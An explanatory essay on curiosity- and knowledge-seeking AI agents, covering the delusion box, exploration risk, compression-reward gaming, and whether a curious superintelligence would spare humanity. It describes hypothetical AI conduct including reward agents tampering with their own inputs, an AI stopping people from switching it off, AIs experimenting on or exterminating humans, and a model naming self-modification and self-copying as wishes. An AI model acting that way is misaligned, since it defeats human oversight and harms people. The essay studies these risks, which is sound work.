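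In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau points out that an agent that wants only knowledge does not face a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because it achieves its goal by exploring. It loses interest in a lever once it knows what the lever does.

### Surprise and information

Orseau's first version looks for observations that it can't predict. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the value it assigns to a plan. In slightly simpler notation, this is

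entropy-seeking value = − Σₑ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

Here e is a series of observations the agent might receive if it follows the plan, and ξ(e) is the probability the agent gives that series, averaged over all the worlds it thinks possible. The sum is the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about what it will see. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 10 bits for ten tosses, and 0 for an outcome the agent is certain of.

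This works in a world without chance, where the same actions always produce the same observations. There, the agent is unsure what it will see only when it is unsure which world it is in. Chance adds uncertainty that learning can't remove. Like Schmidhuber's first curious program, the entropy-seeking agent can then get stuck watching television static, and Orseau says it may do so forever.

The formula has another weakness. Some programs on the agent's list may stop without producing another observation. Unless theorists rescale the probabilities, the agent can treat this possibility as something to learn. In an example by Leike and Hutter, the agent prefers an action that teaches it nothing, valued at 0.5, to one that could reveal which of two worlds it is in, valued at 0.432.

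Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solve the problem of noise by changing the goal. Their agent maximises the information it expects to gain about which world it is in:

information-seeking value = Σᵥ w(v) Σₑ v(e) log₂ [v(e) / ξ(e)]

Here v is a possible world, w(v) is the probability the agent currently gives it, and v(e) is the probability of the observations e in that world. The formula measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about the world to change. If every possible world gives the observations the same probability, then v(e) equals ξ(e), the logarithm is 0, and the agent places no value on seeing those observations.

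Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. It has four options:

| Option | Uncertainty about what it will see | Expected information about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a screen that shows one of 16 pictures at random | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Open a door with a red wall behind it in one world and a blue wall in the other | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Read a gauge that names the right world 80 percent of the time | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
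| Sit in a dark room | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent watches the screen, and the information-seeking agent opens the door. The last column is the middle column minus the uncertainty due to chance. For the gauge, that is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. In worlds without chance, the two columns are equal, so the two agents want the same things, as Jan Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

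Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions leading to traps it could never escape. The agent wants to learn, and it would have nothing to learn in a trap where everything always looks the same, even though it could predict its future there perfectly.

This goal differs from human curiosity. A football fan who knew each team's exact chance of winning would still want to know the score, but the information-seeking agent would not, because it would learn nothing more about the laws of its world from the score of a match decided by chance.

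The agent can also run out of things to want. If its uncertainty at the start amounts to 1,000 bits, it can't expect to gain more than 1,000 bits in total. In the example with two worlds, once it has opened the door, it has learned everything and is indifferent between all its options. In a universe like ours, reaching that point might take an extremely long time.

Nobody can build either agent exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a computer program could approximate one. Its answers would eventually settle as close to the right ones as anyone liked, but nobody could tell when they had.

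### The delusion box

An intelligent agent in the real world might learn to tamper with its own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau represent this possibility with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that the agent can program to change any of its observations before they reach it. They ask which of four ideal agents would use the box.

The first agent wants reward, which it receives as a number between 0 and 1 among its observations. It can program the box to show a 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves a real box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most

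P × r + (1 − P) × 1

This is an upper limit on the value of honest work, because it assumes that the agent would earn the maximum reward if there were no box. Using the box is still the better choice once P > 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67. When P is 0.7, the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most 0.65. An agent that already does well needs to be surer, and if r is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The agent might start using the box at a lower P, because these thresholds are upper limits.

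The second agent has a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Ring and Orseau define the goal by what the agent observes, so convincing fake observations count as much as genuine ones. Suppose the honest route takes ten steps and the box can produce the right observations in three. The agent will use the box if it thinks the chance that the box is real is even slightly above 1 in 128.

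The third agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show something completely predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and never looks at the world again.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. It already knows what it has told the box to show, so seeing the result eliminates no possible worlds. It might try the box for a while to learn how it works, but Ring and Orseau argue that it would not use the box consistently. Orseau says in the interview that an agent can't fake knowledge, because it can't put anything into its surroundings that it doesn't already know.

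Wanting to be right is therefore quite different from wanting to find out, although both might sound like a scientist's motive. Given the box, an agent that wanted to be right would blind itself, while one that wanted to find out would go on investigating. The two might still behave alike in a laboratory where they couldn't touch their own inputs.

These are informal arguments about ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The argument about knowledge also assumes that the agent plans with full knowledge of its world, though Ring and Orseau expect an agent that is still learning about its world to behave similarly. But this is the early kind of knowledge-seeker, which looks for unpredictable observations, so it could still stare at static. Orseau accepts that this could be called self-delusion too.

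Orseau suggests that knowledge may be the only interesting goal that an agent can't fake achieving. This seems too strong. The machine that wants titanium cubes wants actual cubes, not pictures of them, so the box wouldn't help it get what it wants. His suggestion is more plausible for goals that depend only on what an agent observes.

Ring and Orseau then let the world overwrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box has all the reward it wants as long as it keeps running. Under some simplifying conditions, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive. A knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive, but it could live for a very long time in a sealed vault and learn nothing, so survival is not enough for it. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an artificial general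 intelligence. They base this on whether the agent would deceive itself and do not consider how it would treat anyone else.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

Thorough exploration is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves this for agents that want reward and explore enough to become optimal in every computable world. Of the three such agents it discusses, two explore by behaving like the information-seeking agent for a while, and the third uses the posterior sampling that Branwen recommends.

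"Optimal" here means only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent that falls into a pit nothing could climb out of still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

Suppose such an agent lives among unfamiliar mushrooms. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. The agent eats ten mushrooms, gets nothing from them, and gives up mushrooms for good.
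2. One of the computable worlds matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the eleventh mushroom brings maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that never eats the eleventh mushroom is not optimal in that world. Since the agent has to be optimal in every computable world, it must eat another.
4. The same argument applies after 11 mushrooms, or after a million, so the agent never stops trying them.
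5. If each mushroom has at least some fixed chance of killing the agent, one eventually will.

If each mushroom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the agent, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 mushrooms and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. The same argument applies to any other behaviour that the agent keeps getting chances to try.

The theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that had found one would have no reason to try anything else. The three agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss try everything even without this assumption.

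An agent can escape destruction only by losing the opportunity for it, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They give the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient could use even a pen to kill themselves. An agent that can't reach anything dangerous can't do much else either. By their theorem, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't try it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

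AIXI can make the same decision, because it explores only when it expects more reward from doing so. In one example, a button always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second button either never gives a reward or starts giving 1 at some unknown time. The agent thinks these are equally likely, and it values later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. At the start, a plan that includes one press of the second button is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, another press is worth at most about 0.455, so it never tries again. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, even though the agent may miss a large reward.

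The theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that wants only knowledge. Such an agent's only reason to avoid destruction is that it couldn't learn anything afterward. Suppose it gets a single chance to run an experiment that would yield 5 bits but has a 1 percent chance of destroying it. If it still has 1,000 bits to learn elsewhere, it loses 10 bits on average by taking the risk, so it declines. If it has only 300 bits left to learn, it loses 3 bits on average, so it accepts. If it can postpone the experiment, it will run it last, when being destroyed would no longer stop it from learning anything else.

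Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. Their agent, Mentee, learns about both the world and how the mentor behaves. At each step, Mentee estimates how much information it would gain by letting the mentor choose its actions for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it does whatever it currently expects to bring the most reward.

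Mentee provably does at least as well as its mentor eventually, while the chance that it hands over control falls toward zero. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep learning a lot from the mentor forever. In a simulated grid of 100 squares with hidden rewards and permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 percent of its steps. It collected more reward than the mentor and more than any of the three agents that explored for themselves, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

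Mentee can still destroy itself if it draws a wrong conclusion while acting alone. Its mentor must also avoid exploring recklessly. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to parents who let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. A superintelligence would outgrow this help because it would want to ask questions that no human had asked, and a human mentor wouldn't know which experiments were safe.

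### Puzzles an agent makes for itself

A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from fake observations, but it might fill the world with things that are easy to learn. Yudkowsky raised this problem at the 2009 Singularity Summit, after Schmidhuber gave a talk on rewarding an agent for compression progress, the number of bits it saves by learning to compress its data better.

Yudkowsky recalls his objection in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk at Stanford University. He had told Schmidhuber at the summit that science would earn this reward, but that an agent could earn much more of it by building a box that encrypts a regular stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

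Suppose the box encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. The result looks random and the agent can't break the cipher, so it has to store all 1,000,000 bits. Then the box reveals the key. The agent can now replace the stream with a 3,000-bit decryption program, the 256-bit key, and about 44 bits that mean "a million 1s". The total is about 3,300 bits, so the agent has saved about 996,700.

The box then starts again with a new key. The agent already has the decryption program, so once it has the key, it can compress the new stream to 300 bits, saving 999,700. In the earlier example, discovering a law of planetary motion saved 500,000 bits, and only once. The agent saves almost twice as many every time the box runs, while learning almost nothing about the universe.

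Yudkowsky uses the case to argue more generally that people who propose a goal for a machine tend to imagine ways of achieving it that they would like, such as science and art. A machine would search through many more possibilities, and the best one by its own measure might be something nobody had thought of.

An agent that calculated its information gain exactly would not fall for this trick. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so once the agent understands how the box works, there are at most 2²⁵⁶ streams it could see. It can therefore learn at most 256 bits of information from the whole million-bit stream. Those bits are noise if the key is picked at random, and the agent already knows them if it picked the key itself. With unlimited computing power, the agent could also find the key by trying every possible one, so it would learn nothing when the box revealed it.

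| How the agent measures its gain | Gain from running the box again |
|---|---|
| Bits saved by a compressor that can't break the cipher | About 999,700 |
| Exact information, when an unknown fact about the world fixes the key | At most 256 |
| Exact information, when chance picks the key | 0 |
| Exact information, when the agent picks the key | 0 |

A real agent would have to estimate its information gain, and some estimates bring the problem back. If it measured how much its predictions improved, it would record an enormous gain when it went from guessing half of the bits correctly to knowing all of them. It could get a more accurate estimate by counting the possible keys. It could do this without breaking the cipher, but it would have to know how the box worked, which it would if it had built the box.

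The difficulty with this solution is that an agent with unlimited computing power could already work out every provable theorem, so a proof would give it no information about which world it was in. To real mathematicians, a proof is a little like the key to a box of encrypted 1s, because it reveals something already settled that they hadn't been able to work out. If designers want a limited agent to value mathematics, they have to reward it for discoveries of this kind. They then need a way to tell a deep theorem from a box of encrypted 1s, and neither formula provides one.

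### Knowledge at any price

Even an agent that never deceived itself could be dangerous to others. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) considers what very powerful AIs would do with various goals that sound benevolent, including "maximize wisdom". Özkural thinks a badly programmed AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity, but he calls the goal of extracting more information "rather ruthless". An AI with this goal might build particle accelerators out of black holes, which could be harmless if they were far away, but it might also torture people to measure how much pain they can tolerate. Or it might be an "infovore" that devours whole star systems and stores them digitally in its archive.

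The value functions count only information, so if a painful experiment yields 6 bits and a harmless one yields 5, the agent chooses the painful one. Teaching it ethics would not by itself change that choice. The agent might know exactly why people object to torture, and might even have valued learning this, but their objection would not lower the value it assigns to the experiment.

Özkural suggests that designers could constrain the agent by confining it to one region of space for a limited time, or by giving it a fixed energy budget and having it wait for a new command when the budget ran out. He also suggests forbidding it to interfere with other intelligent agents, though he expects this rule to be harder to specify, and combining the love of knowledge with a second goal, such as preserving life.

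A tight energy budget would limit how many experiments the agent ran and give it even more reason to choose the most informative ones, however painful they were. How much a second goal changed those choices would depend on its weight. Suppose the designers make the agent subtract 2 bits from the value of each painful experiment. The painful experiment that yields 6 bits is then worth only 4, so the agent prefers the harmless one that yields 5. It would still choose a painful experiment that yielded 20 bits, unless the designers had ruled out painful experiments altogether.

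## Would a curious superintelligence keep humans alive and free?

An agent that wanted only information would choose a painful experiment over a harmless one if it learned more that way. Elon Musk nevertheless thinks curiosity is the motive most likely to make a superintelligence good for humanity. When Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to build an AGI whose main purpose was to understand the universe. He argued that such a machine would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

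### Musk's case

Musk has two reasons for preferring curiosity to a programmed morality, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk says somebody would have to decide whose morality to program, and he fears that an AI taught to be good could flip into its opposite, much as the video-game hero Luigi has an evil counterpart, Waluigi. Alexander shares the first worry but sees little evidence for the second. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, yet he has never seen it start praising Hitler. He adds that the same flip could turn a curious AI into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

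In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Musk set out the argument more fully. It goes roughly like this:

1. A mind can't understand the universe unless it exists and is curious.
2. An AI that wants to understand the universe will therefore want intelligence to last, spread and take many forms.
3. If it is curious about everything, it will want to see what becomes of humanity.
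4. Killing humans would gain it a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and would destroy the information associated with humanity.
5. It will therefore prefer a future in which humanity grows to one with only rocks.

Musk says that these are probabilities and not certainties, and that trying is better than not trying.

Besides curiosity, Musk has said that an AI should value truth and beauty. "If AI cares about those three things, it will care about us," he says in a statement on Quotewise. He expects truth to keep the AI from going insane, curiosity to lead it to foster humanity, and a sense of beauty to make the future great. Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe* traces these ideas to a podcast with the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, where Musk warned against forcing an AI to accept falsehoods.

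Love of truth and beauty doesn't add much protection, so the case that a superintelligence would keep humans alive and free depends mostly on curiosity. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics while working for terrible governments. Musk answered that they were stuck in systems they couldn't escape. That may explain their conduct, but their love of truth still didn't stop them from serving those governments. A machine could also have a strong sense of beauty and find crystals lovelier than people.

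### Why humans might be worth keeping

The claim about lost information is the strongest part of Musk's case. Life on Earth has had only one history, and a machine that destroyed what that history produced could not rerun it. Leaving humans alone would also take very few resources. Schmidhuber notes in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 Scientific American essay, that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

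Suppose a machine could learn a trillion facts by using all of that light. Each billionth of the light would yield 1,000 facts on average, but the machine would run its most informative experiments first, so the last billionth might yield only 10. If it could learn 50 facts by watching humans, it would learn more by leaving Earth its sunlight.

But the machine would have other options, such as rearranging human society into thousands of experiments, which might teach it 80 facts. Soares argues more generally that keeping humans around is not the efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi objects that Musk compares humans only with trivial alternatives such as rocks. An AI trying to observe as many interesting things as possible would compare every possible use of Earth, and it would be surprising if the best one were to leave people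 alone and see what happened.

Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied that robots would be copies of one another, but thezvi asks why the AI wouldn't make them different. Alexander imagines that an AI might study humans for a thousand years, then find sentient lizard-people more interesting and replace us with them. He also imagines that it might decide the most complex thing about us is how our fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

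This objection is weaker than it looks, because a machine with a whole galaxy would have room for both humans and the lizard-people. Experiments on humans are a bigger problem for Musk's argument, because the AI would need human subjects however much room it had.

### When the interest runs out

Musk's argument depends on the AI staying interested in humans, but Schmidhuber expects that interest to fade. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. He expects them to become much more interested in one another later, and most to move into space, where there is far more energy. His theory implies that their interest in humans will fade, because an agent gets no reward for studying something it can't compress any further.

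Schmidhuber doesn't think this should frighten anyone. In an interview for BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can cooperate or compete with. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. People are much smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them all. Schmidhuber therefore expects humans to survive even after AIs lose interest in them and leave, whereas Musk thinks humans will survive because AIs will stay interested.

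The comparison with ants and frogs is not very reassuring. Schmidhuber admits that people have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. About two in five amphibian species are now at risk of extinction, largely because people have taken over their habitats, even though few people wish frogs any harm. Schmidhuber also expects self-replicating robot factories to transform the solar system. If they gathered all the Sun's light, Earth would freeze. They could prevent this by leaving a small gap for sunlight to reach Earth, but machines that had learned all they wanted to know about life might have no reason to do so.

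Fading interest could also hurt people long before the AI left. Alexander says scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen and, once they knew, gone back to experiments such as measuring how long rats would struggle before drowning. An AI that had seen enough of human flourishing might likewise turn to experiments that hurt people.

Musk could reply that humanity keeps changing, so nobody can finish studying it. This would delay the problem, perhaps for a very long time. But a superintelligence might eventually understand people well enough that only the details surprised it. It couldn't predict who would win next year's elections, but it might care about the results no more than Schmidhuber's agent cares about static on a television screen.

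### Specimens and simulations

Even an AI fascinated by humans might not want to keep them alive. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulations. If detailed simulations took too much computing, it could use crude ones, like the citizens in the game SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, and eventually take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

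The best reply is that scans can miss things. In the eighteenth century, people ruined many of the ancient scrolls from Herculaneum by trying to open them. Researchers can now read parts of some unopened scrolls with X-rays, and would learn more if their predecessors had left the others closed. A superintelligence should know that it might later think of questions its scans couldn't answer.

Suppose a curious superintelligence could learn 10 more facts by killing all humans, but living humans could teach it 200 if its scans had missed something important. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance of this, killing them would lose it 20 facts on average and gain it only 10, so it keeps them alive. Once it thinks the chance is below 5 percent, the average loss is less than 10 facts and it no longer has a reason to wait. It would postpone killing humans without ruling it out, like the information-seeking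 agent that saves a deadly experiment for last.

If this reply is right, early extermination is less likely, but the reply only gives the AI a reason to preserve humans as evidence, which doesn't protect each person. An AI worried about gaps in its scans might keep a few thousand humans and kill the rest. It could also dissect some of those it kept, as long as enough were left.

### Being interesting to a scientist

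One of Alexander's objections is that many researchers find fruit flies fascinating, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. If it found both interesting, it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. The arguments that humans provide unique evidence and that Earth uses little sunlight don't answer this objection, because the AI would be keeping humans alive to experiment on them.

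People sometimes respect what they study. Musk mentions that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation. A more direct example is the US National Institutes of Health's decision in 2015 to stop supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees. There was still plenty to learn from them, but many people thought it wrong to treat them that way, and an earlier review had found most of the research unnecessary.

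Respect of this kind would answer the objections about fruit flies and dissection. It could also last after the interest fades, as when someone looks after an old dog that no longer does anything surprising. But curiosity doesn't automatically produce such respect. Schmidhuber says parents let children explore but punish them for burning ants with a magnifying glass. The child who burns ants may be very curious, and the parents have to teach concern for the ants separately.

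So the hopeful case is much better if the AI cares about humans as well as being curious. The small amount of sunlight matters again here. In the earlier example, the machine would learn 80 facts from experimenting on humans and 50 from watching them, so it would give up only 30 out of about a trillion by leaving them alone. A machine that was only curious would still want those 30, but one that cared even slightly about what happened to people might gladly do without them.

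Alexander would accept curiosity on these terms, since he calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI and objects only to making it the whole plan. But if concern for humans is what protects them, somebody has to decide what that concern includes, which brings back Musk's question about whose morality to program. Musk doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), he has also called SpaceX employees the AI's "parents".

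### Getting the right curiosity into the machine

All of this assumes that developers can give an AI the curiosity they have in mind. Alexander imagines an AI that earns a reward whenever it acts curious. It finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test. It might still have learned any of several goals:

| What the AI has learned to want | What it might do once it is powerful enough |
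|---|---|
| To know where every atom in the solar system is | Empty the solar system, so that there is nothing left to be unsure about |
| To know about everything that already exists | Forbid people to have children, who would only complicate matters |
| To observe whatever is most complex | Replace humans with random noise |

Musk claims that the AI will want to know where humanity is going. Thezvi makes a similar point in response, that the easiest answer to be sure of is "nowhere". An AI that wanted to be certain might gain much by making that answer true, but one that wanted to find things out would not.

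None of the earlier replies answers this objection. A machine that wants random noise doesn't need humans as evidence, and developers who can't reliably train the right curiosity may not be able to train the right concern for people either. Alexander accepts that every AI company has this problem. He thinks it is harder for Musk because a company can work out how to make an AI follow orders while selling it as an office assistant, but curiosity isn't very useful for office work.

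Since then, xAI has become part of SpaceX, trades as SpaceXAI, and sells office assistants, as other AI companies do. When it released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company was pitching it mainly for coding and other work, though Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says the next version was trained by reinforcement learning on office work, programming and computer-aided design. Its standing instructions steer it toward honesty and truth-seeking.

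xAI also trains its models directly against lying. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes how another language model judges how severe bad behaviour is during training and lowers the reward accordingly. In a test that pressures models to lie, Grok 4.20 lied 27 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4. But a model could report its beliefs honestly without being curious. The two behavioural tests in the Grok 4.6 card measure lying and giving in to a user who is wrong, not curiosity.

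When xAI asked Grok 4.20 what it would do without any duties or constraints, its answers included exploring the universe, which sounds like what Musk hopes for. They also included modifying itself, increasing its own intelligence and spreading copies of itself. xAI's list of these answers does not include looking after humans. Like other models' accounts of themselves, this is weak evidence either way.

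### Alive, free and well treated

Whether a curious AI would keep humans alive is a separate question from whether it would treat them well, and freedom is different again. The answers depend on what the AI wants from humans:

| What the AI wants | Are humans alive? | Are they free? | Are they well treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see how humans develop undisturbed | Yes, unless they destroy themselves | Mostly | It leaves them alone, even in a plague |
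| To see how humans respond to different conditions | As many as it needs | No | Only in some of the experiments |
| Nothing more, because it understands them | Only if they aren't in the way | Only if they aren't in the way | No |
| To understand humans and see them do well | Yes | If it thinks freedom is good for them | Yes, by its own standards |

Curiosity gives an AI a better reason to leave humans free than to make them happy. Zoologists can't learn how wolves live in the wild by watching wolves in cages, and an AI that wanted to know what humans would do by themselves would have to let them do it. But it would also have to stay out of their wars and famines. Musk has said he wants "an age of plenty", and an AI that provided one would no longer be observing what humans do by themselves. A curious AI would also need only one undisturbed population, and could do as it liked with everyone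 else.

Even that population's freedom would have limits. An AI can't learn anything after people switch it off, so it would have a reason to stop them from trying. Musk told Patel that he doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. Landymore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that Musk later told employees this loss of control was inevitable, and gave it as a reason for his company to build the technology first.

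Musk considers the Culture the closest thing to a good outcome. It is a society in Iain Banks's novels where machines far more intelligent than people run nearly everything and the people live in comfort. Thezvi considers it fairly dystopian, because almost nothing the humans do there matters. They disagree about whether a comfortable life is enough without any say in the future. But the machines in those novels are fond of people, and curiosity alone wouldn't guarantee that fondness.

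Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, at least at first. Musk could then order it to be as curious as possible, and if it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. If curiosity were its final goal from the start, it would have no reason to obey.

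## What the answer changes in singularity scenarios

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that have a reason to build their successors. If only a love of discovery could supply that reason, there would be no explosion without curious machines. Motives would matter again after the explosion, because they would affect how a superintelligence treats people once nobody can tell it what to do.

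### An explosion that stalls

In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), neuroscientist Ed Boyden argues that people who forecast a singularity think too much about intelligence and too little about motivation. A machine would have to pursue a goal persistently to change the world, and it might not. He finds it just as plausible that a superintelligence would resemble Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who mostly sits around and complains. It might calculate that the Sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead.

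Boyden also worries that a more intelligent mind would see so many possible actions that it couldn't choose among them, or that it might get hooked on something that only simulates success, as people do with drugs. He concludes that designers need to build in "motivation amplification", a lasting desire to give each successor self-sustaining motivation.

He compares a stalled explosion to a fixed point, which is a value that a function leaves unchanged. Take a function that halves a number and adds 10:

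f(x) = x/2 + 10

The function that halves a number and adds 10 has a fixed point at 20, because halving 20 and adding 10 gives 20. Applying it repeatedly to 100 gives 60, 40, 30, 25 and 22.5, while starting from 4 gives 12, 16, 18 and 19. Both sequences approach 20. Doubling also has a fixed point, at 0, but repeated doubling moves every other number further from it. People have this kind of function in mind when they imagine an intelligence explosion.

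Boyden gives no formula for machines, but a made-up one shows how the idea could apply to them. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 100 on some scale and builds a successor that is 50 percent more intelligent. In one line of machines, motivation stays the same and so does the rate of improvement. In another, each machine is half as motivated as the one before and achieves half the percentage improvement:

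| Generations after the first | Motivation stays the same | Motivation halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 188 |
| 3 | 338 | 211 |
| 5 | 759 | 231 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 238 |

The last column never reaches 239, no matter how many generations follow. Every machine in that line could have done better but didn't want to. Boyden thinks a whole society could end up the same way, with people watching videos forever.

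All of this depends on motivation falling as intelligence rises, and Boyden's evidence for that comes from fiction and human weaknesses. People may lose motivation when they learn that the Sun will burn out, because they want their work to last, but a machine that wanted to make as many titanium cubes as possible would work faster. The worry about having too many options is also doubtful, since knowing when to stop deliberating is part of planning well.

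Addiction is harder to dismiss. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) guesses that his ideal agent AIXI would avoid drugs because they would kill it and cut off its later rewards. But Ring and Orseau's delusion box gives an agent the maximum reward without killing it. An agent with such a box might still make itself more intelligent to stop anyone from taking the box away, but only until it judged the box safe. It would then be very close to Boyden's fixed point.

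### Machines that decline to build successors

Chalmers considers many possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion, including disasters, energy shortages and limits to intelligence itself. He thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, meaning a lack of interest in creating successors or a decision not to create them. Hutter agrees that disinclination is the most likely obstacle, though he doesn't think it very likely.

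Most people might turn against the project as it came closer, and governments might use laws, money or armies to stop it. Later, the machines might be reluctant to build a successor, either because their designers made them so or because they had worked out that it would be bad for them.

A machine might well work this out. Suppose the cube machine can make 1,000 cubes by itself. A more intelligent successor could make 10,000 if it also wanted cubes, but would make none if it wanted something else. Building the successor would produce more cubes on average if the chance that it will want cubes is above 10 percent. But even at 60 percent, the machine might prefer to spend a few years checking the successor's goals first. A machine that loved knowledge would have the same worry, because its successor might want something else. Curiosity therefore doesn't guarantee that an intelligence explosion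 will be fast.

Chalmers notes that a single machine that greatly valued creating better machines might be enough to overcome this reluctance, provided it came first. If other advanced machines already existed, they might stop it from doing so.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has suggested that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off, because values need a rich environment to develop. Chalmers answers that this is no problem for a machine in such an environment. His answer is reasonable, but a rich environment could give a machine many different values, and some might make it content to stop improving itself.

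### Getting smarter for the sake of something else

The usual reply to Boyden is that a machine could want more intelligence without loving discovery, because it helps with almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later listed cognitive enhancement among the instrumental goals that very different agents would share. Hutter expects limited versions of AIXI to improve themselves because this would bring them more reward.

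Suppose the cube machine has 1,000 hours and makes one cube an hour. It can also upgrade itself as often as it likes. Each upgrade takes 100 hours and doubles its speed:

| Upgrades before it starts on cubes | Hours left for cubes | Cubes made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 600 | 9,600 |
| 8 | 200 | 51,200 |
| 9 | 100 | 51,200 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that cares only about cubes does best if it upgrades itself eight or nine times, so it should spend at least 80 percent of its life improving itself. Anyone who watched its first 800 hours would probably think it was devoted to AI research.

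How far the machine upgrades itself depends on its goal and on what the upgrades achieve. If it had only 150 hours, it would do better not to upgrade. If each upgrade added one cube an hour to its speed instead of doubling it, the machine would stop after four or five. A machine that wanted only to answer one question and then wait for the next would have little reason to start upgrading. Boyden is therefore right that some very intelligent machines would let an intelligence explosion stall, but only those with modest goals would do so, and many goals are more ambitious.

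### Aims that companies assign

A simpler reply is that the machines doing AI research today don't need a reason of their own, because companies give them the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

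The agents are improving quickly, but their results are uneven across tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in October they completed without help an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

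METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would produce a tenfold increase in a year.

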